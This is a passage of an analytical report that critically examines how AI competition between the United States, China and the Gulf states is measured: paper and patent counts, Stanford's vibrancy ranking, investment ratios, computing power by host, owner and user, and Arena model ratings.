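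The war has probably done less damage to the Gulf's finances than to its reputation for safety. In March Alexander expected large budget deficits in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. Qatar had lost a fifth of its capacity to export liquefied gas for at least three years. The UAE might still run a surplus, and the richest states' funds are far larger than any likely loss. He found no cancelled AI projects in the Gulf, and MGX joined a funding round for OpenAI three weeks into the war. But he was writing while the fighting continued, too early to know which projects investors would quietly drop. Technology recruiters had already reported a sharp fall in vacancies and applicants.

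The war also casts doubt on the idea that hosting American data centres makes a country safer. The United States went to war although the Gulf states had advised against it, and Iran attacked the data centres partly because they were American. Supporters could reply that the largest sites were not finished, so the United States did not yet depend on them.

### If there is no race

If the United States were not racing China, the case for partnership would weaken the most. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would offer American companies only cheap electricity, which they could weigh against the cost of cooling, the risk of drone attacks and the possibility that the host government would use the technology to spy on its citizens. The US government would still welcome the sales, but would have less reason to rush licences or offer military protection in return.

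A swing state needs rivals who will compete for its support. Without them, the Gulf states would have less bargaining power but more freedom, because Washington would have fewer reasons to object to Chinese equipment. Buying chips from one country and servers from another would be ordinary trade. To some extent it already is. The New Lines Institute observes that AI competition has not split the world into two blocs, and that middle powers have considerable freedom to deal with both sides.

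Dependence would change the least, because Gulf data centres would still run on American chips and American law would still reach the companies that operate them. The June order was reportedly a response to a security problem, and it applied equally to French, Emirati and Chinese users. A US government with no interest in racing China could have issued it, and one that wanted to slow AI down might issue such orders more often.

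## Research papers, patents, talent and country rankings

China publishes more AI papers than the United States and obtains about six times as many AI patents, while American institutions release more of the models that specialists consider important. People arguing that either country is ahead can usually find a figure to support them. Many of these figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

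| Indicator | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in English | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable models | 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| Leading AI authors and inventors | 2025 | not counted | 220,520 |

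Each row uses different rules for what to include and which country to credit, and some of those rules affect the result as much as anything the researchers did.

### Which papers count, and for which country

Stanford HAI counts AI papers using OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. A program classifies each computer-science paper as AI or not, based on its title and abstract. The count for 2024 was about 258,000 AI papers, up from about 102,000 in 2013. It covers only papers in English, so it leaves out articles in Chinese-language engineering journals and understates how much Chinese researchers write. This matters less for work aimed at readers abroad.

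Each country where at least one author works gets one credit for the paper, however many of the authors work there. The credit depends on the author's institution, so a Chinese citizen at an American university counts for the United States. To see what this rule does, imagine that the whole world produced only three AI papers:

- Paper 1 has four authors in China and one in the United States.
- Paper 2 has three authors in China.
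- Paper 3 has one author in the United States and one in the UAE.

Stanford HAI's rule gives China two credits (40%), the United States two (40%) and the UAE one (20%). Dividing each paper equally among its authors would give China 60%, the United States 23% and the UAE 17%. The rule therefore favours countries whose researchers often write with foreigners. When one author has posts in two countries, both get a credit, so a Gulf university could raise its country's count by offering part-time posts to professors in London.

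### Papers with no known country

OpenAlex had no country for 39.25% of the 2024 credits. This happens when a paper omits an author's institution, gives it in a form the database does not recognise, or names a group as the author. Stanford HAI leaves these papers in the total, which lowers every country's share.

China accounts for 17.76% of all papers, or about 29% of the 60.75% whose origin is known.

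| Origin | Share of all AI papers | Share of papers of known origin |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.76% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 11.05% | 18.2% |
| India | 7.55% | 12.4% |
| United States | 7.29% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 17.10% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 39.25% | |

The second column is a better estimate only if the unknown papers are divided among countries in the same proportions as the known ones, and nobody has shown that they are. China's lead over the United States is still fairly safe. To match China, the United States would need a share of the unknown papers about 27 percentage points higher than China's, whereas among the known papers China's share is 17 points higher.

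Year-to-year changes are much less reliable. The American share of papers fell by three percentage points between 2023 and 2024, but the American share of citations hardly moved, from 13.0% to 12.6%. The share of papers with no known country jumped in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's records. Missing addresses could therefore explain most of the apparent American decline.

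Press reports often give China 23.2% of AI publications and 69.7% of AI patents. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, is the source of both figures, which describe 2023; R&D World, a trade magazine, gives the same year for the patent figure. The newer figure for publications is 17.8%, almost a quarter lower. The rise in papers without a country is a likelier explanation for much of that drop than a real one-year decline in China's share.

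### The most-cited papers

Citations are a rough measure of how much other researchers use a paper. The United States has 41% as many papers as China but 61% as many citations, so the average US paper is cited about 1.5 times as often as the average Chinese one.

Stanford HAI also identifies the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year.

| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
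| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The number of American papers fell every year, while nearly all of China's gain came in 2024. Other places gained too, including Australia, which went from 2 papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024.

The same one-credit rule applies here, and the ten places with the most papers in 2024 share 155 credits for 100 papers. Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI counts separately from mainland China, has 15. Some of those papers probably have mainland authors as well, so adding Hong Kong's 15 to mainland China's 41 would count them twice. But if six of the 15 had no mainland author, China and Hong Kong together would have 47 papers, more than the United States. The 2024 list may also change because its papers have had little time to collect citations.

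### Patents

Patent offices worldwide granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, compared with fewer than 4,000 in 2010. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015 and has since fallen to 12.1%, while China's has risen from under 20% to 74.2%. (Stanford HAI's text gives the number of American patents as 15,290 and its chart as 15,920. The chart must be right, because only its figure yields 12.1%.) South Korea leads in patents per 100,000 people with 14.3, followed by Luxembourg with 12.3, China with 7.0 and the United States with 4.7.

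Patent laws differ, so a patent that is easy to get in one country may be hard to get in another. It is also unclear whether patents are counted by the applicant's country or by the office that handled them. One of Stanford HAI's related charts lists the European Patent Office among the countries, which suggests the latter. If so, an Emirati company that patents an invention in the United States adds to the American total.

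A forward citation is a reference to a patent by a later one, and researchers often treat it as a sign of influence. American patents have received 51.9% of all forward citations of AI patents, and Chinese patents 29.8%. These figures cover patents granted from 2010 to 2024, while the 12.1% American share of patents is for 2024 alone, so comparing the two does not show that American patents are far better. The United States had a much larger share of patents in the earlier years, and those patents have had the longest to collect citations.

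A fairer comparison counts citations ten years after publication, when 19% of American AI patents still have none, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. This suggests that a smaller share of Chinese patents prove useful to later inventors, although national habits also affect the result. Inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, and some patent systems encourage longer lists of references. Patents filed in the United States often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese filings cite American patents much less. American inventors may be learning a lot from China, or American filings may just cite more patents overall.

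### Notable models and shared code

Epoch AI's staff keep a hand-picked list of notable models, chosen because they advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. A country gets credit for a model if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works at an institution there, so a model by nine people in California and one in Beijing counts once for the US and once for China.

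The list of notable models for 2025 has 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI released 19 and Google 12, which together is one more than China's total. Alibaba released 11 of the Chinese models. A company that releases several versions of a model in a year can raise its country's total considerably.

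An earlier version of the count had 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2023. The Chinese number has doubled since, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list. Stanford HAI copied the list on 12 February 2026, too early to know which 2025 models would prove historically important.

The count also gives equal weight to a model that leads the world and one that does well on only a single type of task. If American developers released 50 mediocre models and Chinese developers released the best one, the United States would still lead by this measure. Tests of what the models can do are a better guide to which country has the best ones.

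On GitHub, a site for sharing software, the United States has 31.7% of AI projects with at least ten stars from users, and China has 11.0%. The count leaves out Gitee and GitCode, which many Chinese developers use instead. Many GitHub users in China also use software that disguises their location, so Stanford HAI now relies on the location users give in their profiles.

### Do papers still track capability?

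Papers used to be a reasonable guide to who could build the best AI, because the people who built it usually published how they did it. In 2025, companies produced 91.6% of notable models on their own, but they write only about 11% of AI papers. Universities produced one notable model without a partner that year. Neither OpenAI, which had the most notable models in 2025, nor Anthropic appears in Stanford HAI's chart of the organisations with the most highly cited papers.

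The number of the 100 most-cited papers that companies produced by themselves also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The 2024 count must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven. Companies also reveal less about their models than they used to. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models.

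This probably makes the United States look weaker in research than it is, because companies keep so much of its best work secret. Chinese companies have secrets too, and counting papers can't show whose are more valuable. The figures are also old. The newest papers in Stanford HAI's count are from 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and the faster progress that Dario Amodei described in 2026.

Papers are more useful for judging whether China is meeting its 2017 plan's goals for basic theory. China's 41 papers in the top 100 are decent evidence of progress towards those goals, though they are weak evidence of who will build AGI. Published work also shows how many people in a country can understand and reproduce a new method, an ability that helps a country trying to catch up.

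### Talent

Stanford HAI's figures on talent come from Zeki, a company that identifies people through their papers, datasets and models. In 2025 it found 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore led with about 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States.

Stanford HAI's talent data come from Zeki, which does not cover China, so they support its claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country only if China is excluded. *Talent in, talent out*, a study by the European think tank interface, follows more than 1.6 million AI professionals but also leaves out China's domestic workforce. Neither source can show whether the United States or China has more AI talent.

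According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The underlying chart shows net movement (arrivals minus departures) as a monthly average over 12 months. It peaked at 324.6 people in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025, equivalent to a drop in the annual net gain from about 3,900 people to a little over 300.

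So the United States is still gaining people, but far more slowly. More departures may explain part of the slowdown. Among American AI workers who changed jobs, the share who went abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025, according to interface. The slowdown will take years to show in the total because the existing workforce is so large. Even the 2022 gain was less than 2% of the number of people Zeki now counts in the country.

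The UAE's gain in AI talent looks larger by some measures than by others. Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Ranked Among World's Top AI Hubs in New Stanford Index* reports a net inflow of 4.40 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members, among the highest rates in the world. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists AI skills in their profile, and dividing by membership favours a small country that hires many foreigners. Zeki counts only leading authors and inventors. By its count, the UAE had about 3,090 in 2025 and gained roughly 31 that year through migration, while Saudi Arabia had 3,430 and gained about 37.

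Someone who accepts Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory may care more about the LinkedIn figure, because most engineers who apply AI never write a paper.

### How Stanford combines the indicators

Composite rankings try to settle who leads by turning many indicators into one score. The best known is Stanford HAI's. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, compared 36 countries on 42 indicators, which they grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, the economy and infrastructure. They calculated each country's score in three steps:

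1. They put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100. A country's score is 100 × (its value − the lowest value) ÷ (the highest value − the lowest value), so the top country gets 100 and the bottom one gets 0.
2. They took a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar.
3. They took a weighted average of the eight pillars.

In the November 2024 release, which used data for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and India 25.54. The UAE came fifth with 22.72, 0.18 points ahead of France. Fattorini and colleagues attribute the UAE's rank to AI investment, an inflow of skilled workers, several notable models, a fairly even balance of men and women in AI work, and very fast internet.

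The experts who set the weights were four senior members of Stanford's own AI Index team. Each proposed a set of weights, and the tool uses the median. Research received 10 points out of 35, the economy 8, infrastructure 6 and policy 4. The weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The group considered education and responsible AI important but gave them only 2 points each because the data for many countries were poor.

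The published weights show what each indicator is worth. Notable models carry 9 of the 70 points within research, and research carries 10 of the 35 points overall. A country with more notable models than any other therefore gains 9/70 × 10/35 × 100, or about 3.7 points. The same calculation gives these maximums for the 2023 ranking:

| Indicator | Most points a country could gain |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer performance | 6.3 |
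| Internet download speed | 5.1 |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4 |
| Notable AI models | 3.7 |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6 |
| Gender balance among AI workers | 2.9 |

In Stanford's AI vibrancy tool, a country could gain more by publishing a national AI strategy than by producing the largest number of notable models in the world. Internet speed counted for even more, partly because the tool had no 2023 data on chip exports and gave their weight to the other infrastructure indicators. These weights are reasonable for describing how lively a country's AI scene is, which is roughly what Stanford means by "vibrancy", but much less so for predicting which country will build the most capable AI.

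Where data are missing, the tool gives a country the median value of all the countries, which raises the score of a country that would have fallen below the median. China had data for 83% of the indicators in 2023 and may have lost points on the rest, where its true values could be above the median. Saudi Arabia had data for only 57%, below Stanford's usual minimum, but Fattorini and colleagues included it for its strategic importance and advised readers to treat its results with caution.

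### How weights and population change the order

A made-up example with three countries, A, B and C, and only two indicators shows how easily the order of a ranking can change.

| Invented country | Population | AI papers | AI investment | Score, equal weights | Score, investment counts double | Score per person, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | 100,000 | $110 billion | 100 | 100 | 6 |
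| B | 50 million | 40,000 | $10 billion | 12.5 | 8.3 | 10 |
| C | 10 million | 20,000 | $30 billion | 10 | 13.3 | 100 |

Country B scores 25 for papers and 0 for investment, an average of 12.5 with equal weights. Its paper score is 25 because its 40,000 papers put it a quarter of the way from the lowest count to the highest. Country C scores 0 for papers and 20 for investment, an average of 10, so B ranks second. If investment counts double, C overtakes B. If the ranking divides both indicators by population before scoring them, the order reverses, and A goes from first to last.

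Country A stays first under either set of weights because it leads on both indicators. The United States is in much the same position in the real ranking, so its first place is the most reliable result. Further down, the scores are so close that slight changes in the weights can move a country several places, as Fattorini and colleagues warn. Stanford's website lets users set their own weights, but news reports nearly always give the default ranking.

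The real per-person ranking for 2023 put Luxembourg first with 46.84, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29. Per-person scores help show how well a small country has used its resources, but they are a poor measure of power, since Luxembourg's high score would not help it train a frontier model.

The scale also lowers the scores of countries between first and last place on an indicator when the leader extends its lead. If country A's investment rose from $110 billion to $210 billion, C's investment score would drop from 20 to 10, although nothing in C had changed.

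### The UAE's place since 2024

The next release came out in November 2025. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. According to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025), the United States scored 78.6, China 36.95 and India 21.59.

Ullah's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* ranks the UAE eighth with a score of 16.06, behind South Korea (17.24), the United Kingdom (16.64), Singapore (16.43) and Spain (16.37), and ahead of Japan (16.04) and Canada (15.56). The article's per-person scores come from the previous release, which makes it a less than ideal source, but its top three scores match NDTV's.

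The UAE's three-place drop doesn't show that its AI industry shrank. Fewer than two points separated fourth place from tenth, and the UAE was 1.18 points short of fourth. The method had also changed. The 2024 release ranked India fourth for 2023, but the newer one ranks it seventh for the same year, according to AffairsCloud, an Indian exam-preparation site. If the revised method can move India three places for the same year, it could also account for the UAE's drop.

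The gap between the United States and China grew from about 30 points to almost 42, but some of that increase may also come from the new list of indicators. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, another update is due by the end of 2026. The November 2025 release covers 2024, so it does not reflect the chip deals that Washington announced with the Gulf states in 2025.

### Rankings that put the Gulf higher

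Other rankings place the Gulf states much higher. In August 2025 the American firm TRG ranked the UAE second in the world, ahead of China, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UAE Ranked World's No. 2 in AI Capability, Surpassing Tech Giants*. The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia also made the top three. TRG looked mainly at computing power, electricity, the number of AI companies and government readiness. It seems to have given little or no weight to papers, patents and researchers, on which China does well.

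MEA Tech Watch gives the UAE's computing capacity as 23.1 "H100-equivalent megabytes", which is not a real unit. If the figure means 23.1 million H100-equivalents, it exceeds the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimates for the whole world, and TRG must have included data centres that have not been built yet. The Gulf governments' ambitions are real, but a ranking that counts planned data centres as existing capacity cannot show that the UAE is ahead of China.

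Composite rankings also differ in how they scale their indicators. Digital Planet's *The Emerging Geography of AI*, a Tufts University scorecard with 45 indicators, scores countries by their distance from the average, which is set at 50. On Stanford's scale, one country far in front can push nearly everyone else towards zero. Changing the scale can change the final ranking even if the data and weights stay the same, because it alters how much each indicator contributes to the total, though not the order of countries on any single indicator.

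Egypt is not among the 36 countries in Stanford's ranking, so anyone comparing it with other countries has to use broader surveys such as Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. That index covers 193 countries and assesses how prepared governments are to use AI in public services, so a country can do well in it without training a model or owning a large data centre.

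## Investment and computing power: what is counted, and for which country

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The ratio, 23 to 1, is probably the most quoted number about money in the AI race, and people often misquote it. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) adds to its headline "despite spending 23 times less", but the ratio covers only private investment, not all the money that either country spends on AI.

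### What "private investment" leaves out

Stanford HAI takes its figures from the data company Quid. In these figures, private investment means financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The definition excludes takeovers, minority stakes and share sales on the stock market, which together made up about 40% of the $581.7 billion of corporate AI investment worldwide in 2025.

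The definition also leaves out what an established company spends on its own AI. Alibaba can pay for its Qwen models, and Google for Gemini, out of their profits, so Quid has no deal to record. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to fund them and raise their money from investors. Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round in September 2025, more than all Chinese AI companies raised from private investors that year. OpenAI raised $40 billion in another round.

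A few deals of this size can change the ratio a lot. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply a ratio of only about 12 to 1 in 2024. The ratio for 2013 to 2025 as a whole is a little under 6 to 1.

Comparisons in dollars also leave out price differences. Engineers and construction cost less in China, so a million dollars pays for more work there. It doesn't buy a greater number of advanced chips, though, and chips are a large part of what AI developers need. Adjusting for the prices of what AI developers buy would therefore raise China's figure less than the usual cost-of-living adjustment would.

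### Adding state funds and cloud companies

The Chinese state invests in companies through guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return and serve the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's policy chapter. That is about a ninth of what the guidance funds invested in AI companies, but a guidance fund buys a stake that it may later sell at a profit, while a government contract buys a product or research.

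In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. The comparison below leaves it out because the money will take years to spend and some of it will go to other technologies.

Cloud companies spend far more than either government. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, a page on an anonymous data site, gives the capital spending of the five biggest, all of them American, as $443 billion in 2025. Its figure for 2026, based on the companies' own guidance, is $645 billion. (Stanford HAI writes that Google alone spent more than $150 billion in 2025. This looks too high, since it would be over a third of the total for all five.)

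The best available figure for China is Alibaba's three-year plan, which Asia Times puts at about $53 billion, or roughly $18 billion a year. Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei also build data centres. The last row of the table assumes that Alibaba's Chinese competitors together spend twice as much as Alibaba.

| What the total includes | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 to 1 |
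| Plus state money, as a yearly average over the periods above | $288 billion | $20 billion | 14 to 1 |
| The same, if China's funds spent all $184 billion in the last ten of those years | $288 billion | $31 billion | 9 to 1 |
| Plus cloud companies' capital spending, with only Alibaba for China | $731 billion | $48 billion | 15 to 1 |
| The same, if other Chinese cloud companies spent twice as much as Alibaba | $731 billion | $84 billion | 9 to 1 |

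Counting state money narrows the gap, and counting cloud spending widens it again unless Alibaba's competitors are spending heavily. A ratio between 9 and 15 to 1 is a better estimate than 23 to 1, but still rough. The averages for state spending end in 2023 and 2024, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses as well as data centres. The totals also count some money twice. For example, an investor gives money to OpenAI, which pays it to a cloud company as rent, and the cloud company spends it on more chips. This probably inflates the American total more than the Chinese one, because American developers raise much more money and rent much more computing power.

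### How much computing power each country has

Much of this money is spent on chips, so computing power is a useful check on the spending figures. It can be measured in H100-equivalents, where a chip that can do twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two.

The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, which uses data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' work. For example, if a company earned $30 billion from a chip that sells for $30,000, it must have sold about a million of them. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the capacity in H100-equivalents.

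The figure of 17.1 million is probably too low even for the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's chart shows world capacity growing by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of the year and by only 0.5 million in the fourth, so most of the fourth quarter's sales were probably not yet counted. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so any total is out of date within months, though national shares change more slowly.

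Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7 to 1. Epoch AI estimates these shares from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a bare piece of silicon into a finished chip, so trade data can show where they go next. It then adds the chips that China makes itself.

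The American share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls.

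MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) still gives older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which it credits to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Earlier estimates relied on lists of known AI supercomputers, like the one behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and such lists miss undisclosed systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that its Chinese data covered only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound. The customs method depends less on company disclosure, yet it gives China a smaller share. Epoch AI's separate data on chip ownership also suggest a smaller share, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses those data to put China at about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips need.

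Smuggling is the main reason to doubt these figures. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz thinks smuggled AI chips could account for the difference. In an earlier report for Epoch AI, she estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Her median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total.

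That implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's. If the highest smuggling estimate were right and nothing else changed, China would have about 2.9 million, or 17%. The difference would matter a lot to anyone enforcing export controls, but the United States would still have about four times as much computing power as China.

### Why the number of data centres says little

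The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Germany comes second with 529, followed by the United Kingdom with 523 and China with 449. These counts do not measure AI capacity. Germany ranks above China, but the whole European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power by MUFG's figures.

The count of data centers treats a small building full of web servers the same as a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites, some still under construction, have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI computing power. Three of the top 60 are in China.

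Even very large AI data centres differ greatly in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Stanford HAI cautions that its count of data centres does not reflect their size, their computing capacity or how much of that capacity is used.

Liang's figures also imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, more than twice Stanford HAI's figure for seven months earlier. That total is probably somewhat too high because of the sites under construction.

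### Gulf money in American AI companies

The $285.9 billion is money invested in American companies, and some of it came from abroad. Stanford HAI writes in one place that the United States is "committing" more than China, and in another that it has "attracted" more. "Attracted" is more accurate, because the figure counts investment by the country of the company that receives it.

This is why the Gulf's largest sovereign investors appear on the American side of the comparison. Abu Dhabi's MGX is a founding partner in Stargate, with OpenAI, Oracle and Japan's SoftBank. The venture plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in data centres across the United States by 2029, though Stanford HAI does not give MGX's share. The Gulf funds' stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, part of the holdings that Alexander values at tens of billions of dollars, also count as American.

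Crediting investment to the investor's country would barely reduce the American lead, but it could greatly raise the Gulf states' totals. Saudi AI companies received $2.0 billion in 2025. Emirati companies received less than $1 billion, too little to put the UAE in the top 15. Suppose Gulf funds supplied 5% of the money invested in American AI companies that year. That would be about $14 billion, more than Chinese companies received from all private investors.

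Crediting investment to the recipient's country still makes sense for predicting which country will build the best models, because Anthropic's staff in California decide how to spend the money, whoever it came from. But an American total that includes Gulf money depends partly on events in the Gulf. According to Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2026, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the construction of AI data centres, but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

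### Host, owner or user

Computing power is harder to assign to a country than money, because a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve a customer in a third. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped who does what in the AI supply chain and found the same problem throughout. They linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but found only one position on Swiss territory. They found four positions on Vietnamese territory, but only one that belonged to a Vietnamese company. They warn that neither location nor company nationality is enough to show that a government has control.

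Epoch AI's customs data count chips by the country that hosts them. Epoch AI also counts by owner, and reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share is almost as large as the share hosted in the United States, and it excludes every other American owner. American companies must therefore own a good deal of computing power in other countries, unless the difference comes from how Epoch AI built the two datasets. This may also be why Woodward and Rogoyski cite about 90% as the share of computing power that the United States and China control, when the two countries host about 82%.

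Counting by user is the newest approach. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
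| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total, so most AI computing power was not used to build or run the leading American models. Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

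OpenAI alone probably used almost as much computing power as there was in all of China. If the Chinese government had gathered most of the country's chips into a single project, that project might therefore have matched the largest American developer. The government would have had to take the chips from many companies and get Huawei's and Nvidia's chips to work together, which is difficult. Still, a 7-to-1 American lead in national totals does not guarantee that every American developer has more chips than a Chinese national project could have.

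Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. When one of them uses Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, a count by host assigns the chips to Malaysia, a count by owner to the cloud company's home country, and a count by user to China. Epoch AI notes that such rentals are generally legal under American export controls, provided that the customer is not on a sanctions list and does not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude rented computing power, so China's developers have more computing power than even the adjusted totals suggest, by an unknown amount.

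Some chips are hard to assign to a country by any method. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting unused in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same rated speed, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 30% of what mainland China had at the end of 2025. Whether the chips already count as China's depends on whether Hong Kong is included and on who has paid for them.

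### One data centre counted three ways

Abu Dhabi's planned five-gigawatt campus is a good test of the three methods. OpenAI reported having 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At that rate of about 920,000 per gigawatt, the campus's first 200 megawatts would supply about 180,000 H100-equivalents and the whole site about 4.6 million. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the actual totals could be higher.

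Suppose that OpenAI rents the whole campus. The table shows which country gets the credit.

| Method | Who gets the credit | First 200 megawatts | Full campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | UAE | 180,000 | 4.6 million |
| Owner, if Abu Dhabi's G42 buys the chips | UAE | 180,000 | 4.6 million |
| Owner, if an American cloud company buys them | United States | 180,000 | 4.6 million |
| User | United States | 180,000 | 4.6 million |

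At 200 megawatts, the choice hardly affects the comparison between the United States and China, but it determines whether the UAE is counted as having a large AI data centre or none. The United States hosts roughly 12.3 million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts, and another 180,000 would add about 1.5% to the US total.

With 4.6 million H100-equivalents, the full campus would have more than twice the computing power that all of China had at the end of 2025, although China's total will have grown by the time the campus is finished. The campus would make the UAE one of the world's leading AI powers if computing power is counted by host country, but it would extend the American lead if computing power is counted by user.

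The implausible figure of 23 million H100-equivalents for the UAE in TRG's ranking also appears on Voronoi, a data graphics site, next to a count of only about 188,000 chips. For both numbers to be right, each chip would have to be as powerful as about 122 H100s, and no chip on the market comes close.

Whether to count a data centre by its host country or by its owner's country depends on the question. The host government can inspect the data centre, cut off its electricity or seize it, and the host's enemies can bomb it. The owner collects the rent and chooses the customers, subject to its own country's laws and any conditions in the chips' export licences. People who call the UAE a rising AI power are usually counting by host, while those who call it dependent are looking at who owns the technology and who can switch it off.

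In a race to AGI, who uses the chips matters most, because a developer that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model. However, the data on users are the weakest. Epoch AI's estimates by user cover five American companies and no Chinese ones, so they do not measure how far American developers are ahead of DeepSeek or Alibaba in the computing power they use.

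## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Epoch AI, using test results up to December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. Epoch AI measured how long Chinese models took to match American scores on hard tests. Stanford HAI compared how often people prefer the answers of each country's best model. Most people can't tell two good chatbots apart on an everyday question, so a model can be half a year behind on hard tests and still please nearly as many users.

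### Votes on Arena

Stanford HAI's figures come from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464. Stanford HAI describes this 39-point difference as an American lead of 2.7%.

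In an Elo system, the difference d between two ratings gives the leader's chance of winning a vote:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

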